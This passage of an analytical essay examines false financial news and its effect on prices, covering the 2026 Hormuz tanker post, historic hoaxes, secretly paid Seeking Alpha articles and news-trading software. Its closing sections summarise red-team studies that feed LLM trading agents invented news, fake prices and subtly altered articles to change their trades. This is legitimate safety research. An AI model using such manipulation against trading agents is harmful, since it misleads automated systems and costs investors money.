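| Tuesday's settlement | $83.45 | $87.80 |

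An event study would start from the price at 1:01 p.m., which the press reports don't include, but the rebound allows a rough estimate. If the denials returned prices to their levels before the post, those levels were about $85 for US crude and about $90 for Brent, and both fell about 10% from there to their lows. On this estimate, the post caused roughly half of the 19% fall and earlier news caused the rest.

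The post's effect could have been larger. While oil was bouncing, investingLive (2026) wrote that the market had "mostly retraced" the move, which implies that prices had started somewhat higher. Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, says oil had earlier climbed back towards $90. If US crude was still at $90 when Wright posted, it then fell by nearly 15%. But oil was already falling, and some of the selling after 1:02 p.m. might have happened without the post. An effect of 10–15% seems about right, in a market where prices had surged by as much as 29% the day before.

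The same uncertainty affects the recovery. US crude settled $6.72 above its low, recovering between half and four-fifths of what the post seems to have taken off the price. That left a loss of between 2% and 7%. The post may not have caused any of this loss, since the other reasons to sell hadn't gone away. It's also unclear whether oil passed $85 before or after the settlement.

The fall was slower than United's or the one after the Associated Press tweet. If Brent started from $90, two-thirds of its fall had happened by 1:15 p.m. An alert from Newsquawk, a service for traders, is marked 5:14 p.m. with no time zone, which would be 12 minutes after the post if the time is Greenwich Mean Time (Newsquawk's *US Energy Secretary Wright says the US Navy has escorted an oil* (2026)). News agencies send their own alerts directly to traders, but somebody has to notice a minister's post and pass it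 on, which may explain part of the delay. Roytburg reports that a fund that tracks oil futures lost $84 million in ten minutes, but one fund's loss is little guide to the cost to the oil market as a whole.

Accounts also differ on how long the post stayed up. investingLive says about 25 minutes, while Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) quotes the White House press secretary as saying that it came down "pretty quickly". Cingari's article for Benzinga, which had also passed on the tariff headline in 2025, still presents the escort as confirmed, though it is timestamped 1:45 p.m., nearly 20 minutes after the post was deleted by investingLive's count.

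The claim came from a cabinet member's real account, so the usual first check, looking at the source, would have seemed to confirm it. Wider reading would have raised doubts, because General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, had said that same day that the military was only beginning to assess whether escorts were feasible. But Trump had promised escorts a week earlier, and an energy secretary might well know about the first one before the public did.

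### Eight cases compared

The table compares these cases with the Vinci hoax and the false tariff headline. Times are measured from the first item that reached traders. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Case | Origin | Time to the extreme price | Size of move | Time to correction | Left at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairGain, 1999 | Fake Bloomberg web page | — | More than +30% | Same day | +10.3% |
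| Emulex, 2000 | Forged press release | 16 minutes | More than −58% | Same day | −6.5% |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Old article taken for new | 7 minutes | −76% | 23 minutes | −11.2% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Hacked news account | About 2 minutes | About −1% | — | Index recovered in about 2 minutes |
| Twitter bid, 2015 | Fake Bloomberg site | Probably under 5 minutes | Nearly +8% | Within 5 minutes | — |
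| Vinci, 2016 | Forged press release | — | −18.28% | — | — |
| Tariff pause, 7 April 2025 | Unsourced post on X | 7 minutes | Nearly +6% | 22 minutes | Gain gone within 30 minutes; index −0.2% on the day |
| Tanker post, 2026 | Caption error by officials | Probably under 40 minutes | −10% to −15%, estimated | About 25 minutes, by deletion | −11.9% on the day, partly from earlier news |

United's price, like the S&P 500 in the tariff case, reversed direction about 15 minutes before the first official denial. Anyone who had traded on the story had already suffered much of the damage by the time the denial came.

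The three companies with a known closing price all ended the day with part of the false move still in the price. The market moves after both false reports about the White House reversed completely within half an hour. Individual companies may recover less fully because a false story makes investors look again at existing weaknesses, and United's finances were weak in 2008. However, five cases are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

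The eight cases don't show how much an average false story moves a price, because all of them became famous by moving one. The soda-ash articles of 2023 and the AP's mistaken Netflix headline of 2015 had no demonstrated effect on prices and are known for other reasons. Most false stories that don't move a price probably go unrecorded. If 95 of 100 false headlines about companies had no effect and the other five each cut a share price by 20%, the average fall would be 1%. A list of famous cases would include only those five, so its average would be 20%.

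Selection also distorts the evidence on recovery. If nobody exposes a false claim, no correction follows, and the price may continue to reflect the claim until the company's own results contradict it. The table omits such cases, so it probably makes recovery look faster and more complete than it usually is. An unbiased estimate would require a sample of false items collected without regard to what prices did next.

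## How far investors discount false articles

A price move gives a rough measure of how far investors believe a report. Suppose a report would cut a share's value by 40% if it were true, and the price falls by only 4%. Investors have then given the report a chance of about 10%. The general rule is

price change = effect if true × change in the probability that the report is true

The earlier estimate of how strongly traders believed the tariff headline used this rule, which gives high figures for some famous cases. United's shares fell from $11.85 to $3.00 in 2008. If traders expected a bankrupt United to trade at 97 cents, the price in the old article, then at the lowest point they were giving the story about an 80% chance of being true.

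The rule measures a change in belief, so investors' earlier beliefs matter. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the company is free of fraud and $60 if it is not, and investors already put the probability of fraud at 25%. The share then trades at $90, and a 4% fall to $86.40 implies a probability of 34%. The article raised the probability by only 9 percentage points, but investors now think its claim is much more than 10% likely to be true.

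If a true report would cut a share price by 40%, an average fall of 4% across many false ones could mean that investors gave each one a 10% chance of being true, or that they fully believed one in ten and ignored the rest. Nobody knows exactly how much a false report would have moved the price if it had been true. A false article may move a price less than a genuine one because investors doubted it, or because the news it reported was less significant.

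### Articles that companies secretly paid for

To measure the discount over many articles, researchers need a set they know to be deceptive. They got one from an American crackdown on stock promotion. A public-relations firm had offered Rick Pearson, a regular writer for Seeking Alpha, money to promote certain shares without disclosing the payment. He went undercover instead, found more than a hundred articles by other writers who had taken such money, and gave the evidence to the SEC.

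In April 2017 the SEC announced cases against 27 people and firms. Companies had hired promoters, who hired writers to publish favourable articles that looked independent. According to the SEC's *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017), more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that nobody had paid the writer. One writer used at least nine pseudonyms, including an invented fund manager with almost 20 years of experience. One promoter, the actress Kamilla Bjorlin, had a company that paid for hundreds of articles between 2011 and 2014, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018).

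The payments were hidden, but it is less clear how much of the content was false. A&O Shearman's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017), a law firm's note on the cases, points out that the SEC did not allege that the articles misstated facts about the companies. The evidence of falsehood is stronger in some cases. One paid article from September 2013 praised a new drug delivery method at a company called Biozone, which had stopped developing the technology in mid-2012, according to a later SEC lawsuit.

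Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner's *Fake News* (2019) defines a fake article by the writer's intention to deceive. Under that definition, an article that exaggerates a company's prospects counts as fake even if the company later does well, so a price rise after a paid article is not always a mistake.

### Small companies' shares rose, then fell back

Kogan and colleagues, whose style-based method Liu and Moss later borrowed, matched the 171 paid articles, which covered 47 companies, to trading data. Over the three days from publication, an ordinary article on Seeking Alpha or its competitor Motley Fool was associated with a rise of about 37% in trading volume, after allowing for the company's recent press releases and filings. A paid article added roughly another 50%. The share price also moved about 40% more after a paid article than after other articles. Both effects were concentrated in small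 companies with many private investors.

Share prices of the smallest companies rose for months after a paid article and then lost the whole gain. The exact size of these moves is uncertain. The introduction to the 2019 draft reports an average rise of 8% over six months and a loss of 2.5% by the end of a year, but a later section reports a peak of 13% after about 60 days and a final loss of 5%. Shares in the larger companies of this group began falling as soon as the article appeared.

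If the claims were bold, an 8% rise suggests that investors heavily discounted them. If the claims would have doubled a share's value had they been true, the rise implies that investors gave them about a one in twelve chance of being true. But the article was often only part of a campaign. Companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings in the same week, and insiders traded to profit from the rise.

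Galena Biopharma's shares more than tripled, from around $2 in mid-2013 to above $7 the following January, while at least twelve paid articles appeared. The company sold new shares for $32.6 million during the campaign, and seven insiders then sold more than $16 million of their own stock in under a month. The articles can't explain the whole rise. Galena is also an extreme case, and Kogan and colleagues note that the SEC tends to pursue promotions that had a large effect.

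They also applied the style-based method to about 350,000 articles from the two sites. On the known examples, it labelled 18 articles as fake, 17 of them correctly, and missed the other 154 paid articles. In the larger collection, the articles it labelled as fake had an average estimated probability of 45% of being fake, which implies that more than half of them were genuine.

Because the "fake" group also includes genuine articles, any real difference looks smaller than it is. Shares in the smallest companies rose by about 5% in the six months after articles in the "fake" group, compared with articles that were almost certainly genuine, and then returned to their earlier level. If only 45% of the group was fake and the rest had no extra effect, the rise after a truly fake article would be about 11%, close to the figures for the paid articles. Larger companies' shares showed no effect.

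Trading volume after articles in the "fake" group was about the same as after other articles. Liu and Moss say the research shows that investors react as strongly to fake financial news as to real news. That fits the larger collection, but investors reacted more strongly to the known paid articles.

### Distrust spread to genuine articles

Readers do not seem to have noticed the deception. Comments on articles in the "fake" group were no more likely than comments on other articles to contain the words "fake" or "fraud", and less likely to contain "wrong" or "not right".

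In February and March 2014, journalists exposed the Galena promotion and the company disclosed that the SEC was investigating. Kogan and colleagues compared trading in the six months before and the six months after. Afterwards, readers' comments mentioned fakes and fraud more often, and investors traded less on articles of every kind. In the published version of the study, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) estimated that trading volume for small companies fell by 23.5%. Price volatility fell by 1.3%.

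Several results in the 2019 draft support distrust as the cause. Trading also fell after articles on Motley Fool, which the investigation did not involve, but not after company filings, press releases or stories in the Wall Street Journal and New York Times. A general loss of interest in financial news is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Trading fell less after articles by writers with many followers and after articles that mentioned earnings, which readers can check.

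Promoters may have stopped commissioning articles, but that would probably explain little of the 23.5% fall in trading. The share of articles about small companies that the method labelled as fake dropped by about 1.2 percentage points. If each of those articles had added 50% to trading volume, losing them would cut the average by only about 0.6%.

The 23.5% fall in trading looks excessive. The study estimates that 2.8% of Seeking Alpha articles were fake, so a reader who learned this but could not tell which ones would have reason to trust each article only about 3% less. However, trading volume does not measure belief directly, and the share of fakes was probably higher among small companies.

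### More readers, but a smaller price response

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, by Clarke, Chen and colleagues, uses Seeking Alpha data to study the same crackdown, comparing paid articles with a control group of genuine ones. The paid articles attracted more attention, getting about 82% more page views in the 2018 draft, as described by Advisor Perspectives. Commenters did not detect them, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to do so. In the draft, the editors gave paid articles quality scores as high as those for genuine ones.

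Machine-learning programs used features of the language to detect deceptive articles better than Kogan and colleagues' tool, which missed nine in ten of the paid articles. That tool relied on a single honesty score, designed for other kinds of text, and a strict threshold. The contrast suggests that deceptive articles differ from genuine ones in more ways than that score captures. Investors at the time could not have used either method, because the known examples came to light only with the investigation.

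In the draft, price reactions to paid articles did not differ statistically from reactions to matched genuine articles. Similar reactions would mean that investors disregarded the false articles only if they also ignored the genuine ones, so the result doesn't support Advisor Perspectives' conclusion that investors were smart enough to disregard the false ones. In the published version, prices responded less to paid articles than to genuine ones, and trading volume increased by less.

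The investors who set prices may be better informed than the people who write comments, which could explain how the market discounted articles that neither commenters nor editors recognised as false. Alternatively, paid articles may have mostly repeated what companies had already announced, so they would have moved prices little even if everybody believed them. The published study says that the market "appears to price fake news correctly", but a smaller response is consistent with either explanation.

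### Attacks under pen names

*Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) studied articles on Seeking Alpha that urged readers to bet against a share. Mitts, a law professor who consults on legal matters related to such campaigns, excluded companies worth less than $2 billion because their prices are noisy and slow to react. He then matched articles by pseudonymous authors with articles by named authors about similar companies, which gave 2,900 articles from 2010 to 2017, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

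Pseudonymous and named articles both coincided with a fall of about 1% in the share price, measured as an abnormal return. Shares regained about a third of that loss between the second and fifth trading days after the pseudonymous articles, but showed no such reversal after the named ones. This difference makes it unlikely that prices simply bounce back after any bad news.

Someone also seems to have known the articles were coming. Just before the pseudonymous articles appeared, holdings of put options, which gain value when a share price falls, rose relative to holdings of call options, which gain value when it rises. The pattern reversed during the rebound. Few people besides an article's author and the author's contacts could have known when it would appear, but Mitts had no records of who made the trades, so he can't show that the authors made them.

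On 29 November 2016, an author called SkyTides published an article about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, reporting allegations of bribery and of a payoff to a whistleblower. Insulet's shares fell about 7% in two days but were above their earlier price by 5 December. The article may not have contained any false statements, because it mostly reported other people's allegations.

Mitts estimates from the reversals that mispricing totaled more than $20.1 billion. That averages about $11.7 million per article, less than 0.6% of the value of even the smallest company in the sample. The total is large because many articles covered large companies. The estimate assumes that the reversals corrected errors. Two-thirds of the fall remained after five days, and Mitts accepts that the authors may have mixed true information with misleading claims.

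Readers might be expected to ignore anonymous critics altogether, but honest authors also have reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's rules or the fear of a lawsuit. Mitts explains the persistence of the attacks with a model by the economists Benabou and Laroque, in which readers revise their trust in an author after each article:

trust after a wrong article = trust before × (1 − p) / (1 − π)

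Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $1 or nothing, with equal chances, so it trades at 50 cents. An honest author's information is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). A manipulator has equally good information but always reports the opposite of what it suggests. If readers give a new author a 90% chance of being honest, they expect the article to be right 74% of the time (π = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). A negative article then cuts the price by 24 cents, to 26 cents.

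If the article proves wrong, the chance that the author is honest drops to about 69%, and the next negative article cuts the price by only about 12 cents. If the author starts again under a new name, a negative article cuts the price by the full 24 cents again. Consistent with this, reversals and suspicious options trading occurred mainly when an author had no record or a good one, and pseudonymous authors were more likely to stop publishing once prices no longer responded to their articles.

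### Why the results differ

| Study | Articles under suspicion | Companies | Price result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan and colleagues, known cases | Secretly paid for | 47, none of them large | Smallest companies up 8–13% at the peak, then all of it lost within a year |
| Kogan and colleagues, larger collection | Writing style associated with lying | All sizes | Smallest companies up about 5%, then all of it lost; no effect on larger ones |
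| Clarke and colleagues | Secretly paid for | Average value $41.3 million in the draft | Smaller response than to genuine articles |
| Mitts | Negative, under a pen name | At least $2 billion | Down about 1%, a third of it regained by the fifth day |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Mitts found reversals among large companies, where Kogan and colleagues found no effect, but he studied negative opinion pieces rather than paid praise, and he measured reversals over days. A 1% dip that partly disappears within a week would be almost invisible in a chart of average returns over a year.

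Kogan and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues drew on the same investigation but reached conflicting results. Kogan and colleagues found that paid articles raised trading volume by more than other articles did, while Clarke and colleagues found that they raised it by less. A likely reason is that the two studies used different comparison groups. In the 2019 draft, any article about one of the smallest companies was associated with an 81% increase in volume, against 8% for a large company. Paid articles were mostly about small companies, so comparing them with articles about companies of every size can exaggerate their effect. Clarke and colleagues used a matched sample, which should reduce this problem.

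Later studies also disagree. *Fake News and Market Volatility*, a seminar paper that used machine learning to detect fake news, finds that its effect on volatility is brief and weaker than that of real news. *The Ripple Effect* finds that negative fake news moves share prices significantly, especially when a share is hard to trade or markets are uncertain. Both results are compatible with investors usually discounting false articles heavily, but much less for shares that few professionals follow, which is also the best reading of the older studies. Professionals have the least to gain from checking articles about small companies, because they can't make much money by trading against a false article about a $40 million company.

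### What remains after a correction

Experiments can show what individual investors believe, which price data can't. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people recruited online about four invented companies. Analysts had evaluated each company, and participants guessed what percentage of the evaluations were positive, with payment depending on accuracy. They saw one analyst's evaluation, sometimes with a short story to support it, and then learned whether it was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, it contained no information about this company, and a rational reader should have gone back to the starting guess of 50%.

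People's beliefs were still about 1 percentage point away from where they should have been after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a story. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants from the start that the information was irrelevant, so forgetting or missing the correction can't explain it. It disappeared when they replaced the stories with neutral ones. People were also more confident in their beliefs after a false story, and about a third of the effect came from participants who said the story had not influenced them.

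Four points is a small error, and the participants were not professional traders. But an investor who has read a vivid account of fraud may still value the company slightly less after accepting that the account was false. This could be one reason prices don't fully recover after some hoaxes, as long as other investors don't buy the underpriced shares. A wrong figure in an alert should have a smaller lasting effect than a false story about a dishonest finance director.

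### Human and machine authors

All the known paid articles date from before ChatGPT. Some findings about them should apply to text written by language models, because investors respond to what they read and often don't know who wrote it. A false claim about a small company is hard to check whoever makes it. Measurements that depend on style apply less well, because a person can ask a model to avoid telltale habits such as seldom writing "I".

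Ng and colleagues offer the closest comparison of market reactions. They trained a model to recognise the style of fake financial news written by people and by AI, then used it to score genuine coverage of S&P 500 companies. Articles that resembled human-written fakes were associated with lower abnormal trading volume and smaller abnormal returns in either direction. Articles that resembled AI-written fakes were associated with more trading and larger price moves. The researchers see a risk that investors are worse at spotting deception by AI than by people.

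That is possible, but the scores measure how closely an article resembles AI-written fakes, not whether it is false. News agencies use software to write up earnings, and earnings move prices. If those stories read like AI-written fakes, the same pattern would appear without any deception. A better test would randomly assign investors to read false articles written by a person or by a model, without telling them which, and record their trades.

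The Decoder describes an online experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which general readers rated AI-written fake news as slightly less accurate than human-written fake news. About 12% were willing to share either kind. The experiment gives no sign that machine authorship makes a false story more convincing, although the participants were not judging investments and newer models write better.

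The effect of AI-written text also seems to depend on where it appears. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, studied posts from 2022 to 2024. On Seeking Alpha, where editors select articles, AI-written content helped prices reflect information. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum without editorial selection, it was associated with more discussion and more uninformed trading. The study covers AI-written posts in general, most of which may have been accurate.

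The biggest change may be in the number of false articles. Suppose 2.8% of the articles on a site are fake, and AI multiplies the number of fakes by ten while the number of genuine articles stays the same. Fakes would then make up about 22% of articles. If readers still couldn't tell them apart, the probability rule implies that a genuine article should move a price by only 78% of its full effect, down from about 97%. Honest writers about small companies would lose influence, as they did in 2014.

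Established outlets might gain from the same development. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Exposure to the problem of AI-generated misinformation lowered their trust in news, but daily visits to the paper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and 1.1% more subscribers stayed after five months. Although the experiment involved newspaper readers rather than traders, the result fits the Galena case, in which investors became warier of Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool but not of the Wall Street Journal.

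## Trading systems that act on news text

Readers can discount an article they doubt, as investors seem to have done with many paid articles, but a trading program does so only if its builders added a step for it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes an agent that both checks where a news item came from and compares it with other outlets before acting. Simpler programs that trade on news scores also generally have no step for discounting doubtful articles.

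### From text to position

The table breaks a typical program's work into seven steps. The first four are based on von Beschwitz and colleagues' description of RavenPack's software, and the fifth is based on LSEG's count of similar recent items.

| Step | What the program works out | What happens to a false item |
|---|---|---|
| Match the company | Which listed company the text names | It passes, because the company is real |
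| Judge relevance | How central the company is, from 0 to 100 | It scores high if the company is the subject |
| Classify the event | A category, such as a completed acquisition | A definite claim fits a category as well as a true one would |
| Score the tone | A number from 0 (bad news) to 100 (good news), with 50 as neutral | A dramatic claim gets an extreme score |
| Score novelty | Whether similar items have appeared recently | An invented story counts as new |
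| Size the trade | How much to buy or sell, given the scores, trading costs and limits | A limit caps the loss |
| Execute | When and at what price to send the order | A slow order leaves time for a denial |

RavenPack gives an article a relevance score of 100 for a company when it can identify the type of event and the company plays an important part in it. A bank that only advised on a takeover gets about 20. RavenPack recommended that its customers ignore articles scoring below 90, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found that share prices didn't react to those articles.

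If a program of this kind had read the forged Vinci release in 2016, the relevance score would have been close to 100, because Vinci was the subject. The story would also have counted as negative and new, because accounting irregularities and the dismissal of a finance director are very bad news and nobody had reported them before. All of these scores would have described the text correctly, but the events were invented, and no step in the table checks whether reported events happened.

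The novelty score helps the forger, because an invented story has no earlier version to match. The score can catch an old story that comes back, as the one about United's bankruptcy did, if the comparison goes back far enough.

Thresholds offer little protection either. In the simple rule that Feuerriegel and Prendinger tested on German company announcements, cut-offs near the most extreme 10% of scores gave good returns. Such a cut-off screens out bland news, but forged news is rarely bland, so it would often pass. Feuerriegel and Prendinger also left out shares that cost less than €5 because their prices react erratically. That would exclude many of the small companies whose shares rose and fell after paid articles.

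A second version of Feuerriegel and Prendinger's rule trades only if the share price has already been moving in the same direction as the news. This partly protects against false stories, because they calculated the earlier move from closing prices, which a story a few minutes old could not have influenced. A program that looked at the last few minutes would have less protection, because traders acting on the false story would already have moved the price in the same direction. The tariff headline of April 2025 gained credibility among people in much the same way.

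The size of a trade often matters more than the decision to make it. Suppose a fund shorts shares worth 1% of its assets at the bottom of an 18% fall, then buys them back after the price fully recovers. That recovery is a 22% rise, so the fund loses about 0.22% of its assets. If it had shorted shares worth half its assets, it would have lost 11%.

### What wrong scores do to prices

The articles that RavenPack wrongly marked as highly relevant moved prices for about 30 seconds, and most of the move had disappeared after two minutes. To check that the articles themselves weren't responsible, von Beschwitz and colleagues compared them with similar articles from before April 2009, when RavenPack's product went on sale. RavenPack had scored the older articles retrospectively, so nobody could have traded on those scores at the time. In the first five seconds, prices followed the tone of the wrongly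 marked articles more closely after the launch than before it. The reversal was about as large as the initial move but not statistically significant, probably because there were few such articles.

A person cannot read an article and trade on it within five seconds, so von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute the initial move to programs and the correction to people. If they are right, a fabricated fact would probably take longer to correct. Anyone who opened a wrongly marked article could see that it had little to do with the company, but the text of the forged Vinci release supported the score. Half a minute is therefore close to a best case for a correction. In the United case, traders had to find out what had really happened, and the price took far longer to recover.

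The scores also sped up the reaction to relevant news. The economists studied 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012. When the software had correctly marked a relevant article, the first five seconds accounted for 1.3 percentage points more of the two-minute price reaction than when it had missed one. That difference is about a tenth of the average. Shares also became more expensive to trade in those seconds.

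Traders relied more on RavenPack's tone scores in industries where the scores had predicted price moves well. Where past predictions were one standard deviation better than average, the scores' effect on the five-second return almost doubled. This record measures how well RavenPack read the tone of articles, not how many of the articles were true, so a fund that bets more because of it would lose more on the next forgery.

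Press releases produced the strongest effect. In the 2018 version of their paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues explain that releases are timelier than other articles and easier for software to interpret. In the version published in 2020, they add that the software was good at discounting the positive spin in releases. Discounting spin does not help when the facts themselves are invented. The forged Emulex and Vinci documents were both press releases, the kind of text that programs acted on most readily in the study's data, which come from one vendor and end in 2012.

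### Trading before checking

A fund that knows all this may still be right to trade first. Let g be the gain if the report is true, l the loss if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. Then

expected profit from trading at once = p × g − (1 − p) × l

A fund's expected profit from trading on a report is positive when p, the probability that the report is true, is greater than l / (g + l), where g is the gain if the report is true and l is the loss if it is false. With a hypothetical gain of 5 percentage points and loss of 3, the threshold is 3/8, or 37.5%. The fund can therefore expect to profit from trading on a report that it thinks is more likely false than true.

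Suppose the fund could check the report first. The check takes a minute and catches every false report, but by then other traders have taken most of the profit, so a true report earns only 1 point. Checking first earns p points on average and never loses money. Trading at once earns 8p − 3 points on average, which is more when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

| Probability that the report is true | Trade at once (invented figures) | Check first (invented figures) |
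|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 60% | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 95% | 4.6 points | 0.95 points |

For a source that is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check is worth making only if it preserves at least 4.84 of the 5 points of gain, or about 97%.

In Christensen and colleagues' simulation of trading on company results, a five-second delay cost an average of 0.31 percentage points on each genuine announcement. Assuming a false announcement would lose a fund 20%, a five-second check would pay for itself only if more than about one announcement in 65 was false. Forged company results are surely much rarer than that, but claims by anonymous accounts on X may be false that often, so a fund could reasonably check those while trading immediately on official releases.

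The calculation also assumes that a false report causes a loss. Some fast traders close their positions within minutes, before anyone denies the report. A program that sold United's shares short at $11 on the morning of 8 September 2008 and bought them back at $4 would have made a large profit from a false story. For such a program l is negative, and trading is profitable however unlikely the story is to be true, provided that slower traders follow. The people who sold near the bottom bore the loss, which the fund's calculation leaves out.

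### Cheap signals and the reward for checking

Traders who check news before acting on it help the rest of the market by correcting wrong prices. *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) models the choice between acting on a signal immediately, at the risk that it is false, and checking it first, at the risk that the price has already moved. In the model, more traders choose speed when news is more reliable and when fast technology is cheaper. Cheaper technology makes prices more accurate overall, but it also causes more sudden price moves that soon reverse.

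A revised model in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) has a less reassuring result. In the model, a share is equally likely to end up worth $1 or nothing, so its price starts at 50 cents. Some traders buy a cheap early signal, which is informative with probability θ and otherwise pure noise. Others buy a later signal that also reveals whether the early one was informative.

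Take θ = 80% and an early signal to buy. If enough fast traders buy, the price rises to 90 cents. A trader who then checks has two ways to profit:

- There is an 80% chance that the signal was information. The share is worth $1, and buying at 90 cents earns 10 cents.
- There is a 20% chance that it was noise. The share is worth 50 cents on average, and selling at 90 cents earns 40 cents.

The average profit is 8 + 8 = 16 cents. If the fast traders had not moved the price, the checker could have bought at 50 cents whenever the signal was information, for an average profit of 40 cents. The next table repeats the calculation for a less reliable signal. It assumes that few other traders check, since competition lowers checkers' profits.

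| Chance that the early signal is information | Checker's profit if the price has not moved | Checker's profit if it has moved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 cents | 16 cents |
| 30% | 15 cents | 21 cents |

When early signals are mostly noise, traders who check them profit from fast traders' mistakes, so cheaper early signals encourage more checking. When early signals are fairly reliable, fast traders take the profit that would have paid for the checking. Fewer traders then check, and prices become more accurate in the short run but less accurate in the long run. Dugast and Foucault show that the change happens at a reliability somewhere below 50%. Professional news feeds are presumably much more reliable than that, so their customers have the least reason to check.

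The model also shows why a count of price reversals can mislead. The chance that the price moves on noise and then returns is

(1 − θ) × number of fast traders × number of checkers

where both numbers are fractions of the number of ordinary traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the news. With θ = 80% and both fractions at 0.5, false moves happen 10% of the time, and checkers correct half of them. Suppose that cheaper signals raise the first fraction to 0.8 and reduce the second to 0.3. (These changes are invented for illustration.) False moves now happen 16% of the time, but reversals remain at about 5%. An observer who counted only reversals would see no change, while the chance of a false move that nobody corrected would have more than doubled, from 5% to about 11%.

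Some evidence supports the theory. Dugast and Foucault cite a study by Weller, who found that prices contain less information about future earnings where algorithms trade more. But this is only a correlation, and the study doesn't involve false news. The model also treats noise as accidental and doesn't account for a forger, who can choose when to publish and can trade in advance.

Language models could change the result in either direction. They make it cheaper to produce a quick signal from any text, the change that Dugast and Foucault study. They could also speed up checking, for example by finding the original filing within seconds. If checking became nearly as fast as producing the signal, traders would have little reason to skip it.

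### Trading agents fed false news

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested two kinds of trading agent. An adaptive agent decides which tools to use and when, while a procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks, using recorded prices from one October. In the test with false news, the researchers replaced news and social-media posts about certain companies with invented good and bad stories, but left the prices unchanged.

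The table gives the results. The Sharpe ratio is return divided by volatility, so a higher figure means more return for the same risk. The paper reports two clean runs for the procedural agent.

| Agent and news | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Average size of largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 13.70% | 5.72 | 26% |
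| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 30.19% | 4.34 | 43% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 18.49% | 3.20 | 41% |
| Procedural, clean runs | 0.91% and 0.99% | 1.59% and 1.53% | 9.29% and 5.70% | 2.89 and 1.92 | 13% and 12% |
| Procedural, false news | 5.83% | 0.99% | 8.48% | 6.76 | 13% |

Compared with genuine news, false news cut the adaptive agent's return by 6.3 percentage points, or about $317. Volatility fell and the largest loss from a peak barely changed, so false news did not make the agent's portfolio riskier. Most of the extra risk came from giving the agent any news at all, because it then put much more of its money into one share. At one point a single company made up almost 80% of the portfolio on genuine news and 77% on false news.

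Yan and colleagues write that the procedural agent's return under false news stayed close to its clean baseline, but their tables show a return about six times as large as either clean run. Invented stories are unlikely to improve an agent's judgement, so chance probably explains much of the difference. False news may have done the agent little harm because it kept only about a quarter of its money invested and never held more than about 19% of its portfolio in one share. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this fixed structure, not to any ability to recognise false stories.

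In a separate test, the adaptive agent received false prices as well as false posts. When Microsoft and Apple appeared to have lost about 60% of their value, the agent treated the fall as a chance to buy cheaply. It sold everything the next day after a false rebound, and a day later its log still listed nine Apple shares it had already sold. A person would probably have checked the price elsewhere before believing that Microsoft had fallen by 61%.

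### Subtle changes to genuine news

Most known errors by news programs are smaller than an invented crisis, and a second test used alterations closer to those errors. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave altered news to an agent that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. The test covered 60 days in March and April 2023. A second program altered genuine articles and chose each new alteration based on the agent's earlier reactions. Liu and colleagues do not name the agent's language model, so the agent is hard to compare with current models.

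The seven named types of alteration were giving the wrong cause for an event, reversing the direction of a move, changing the tone, inserting wrong figures, using figures from another period, confusing one financial measure with another, and naming the wrong company. An eighth category covered anything else. Several of these resemble mistakes that newsroom software makes on its own, such as the wrong date in Bloomberg's tariff summary.

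The researchers report percentages, which the table converts into numbers of decisions out of 60.

| Test | Share of altered items among those the agent retrieved | Decisions that changed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine news only | 0% | — | 23.50% |
| Full AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 | 22.27% |
| Rewording without the altered financial details | 58% | 13 | 38.21% |
| Full AutoRedTrader, with price history as a check | 42% | 11 | 32.26% |
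| Three rival methods | 35–73% | 9–13 | 39.86–52.73% |

The altered details seem to account for little of the effect. When the researchers reworded the articles without altering details, 13 decisions still changed, compared with 16 when they altered details too. A language model may choose differently when the wording changes. A repeat run on unchanged news would have shown how many decisions vary by chance. The full method also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish false news could not do. Without the altered instructions, 14 decisions changed.

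The check with price history gave the agent a summary of recent price patterns before each decision. It reduced changed decisions from 16 to 11, which is promising, but a difference of five in 60 could easily be due to chance. The returns are even less informative. The rival methods fed the agent misleading news and roughly doubled its profit, which is good evidence that two months of Bitcoin prices are a poor test of an agent's judgement.

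### A larger test

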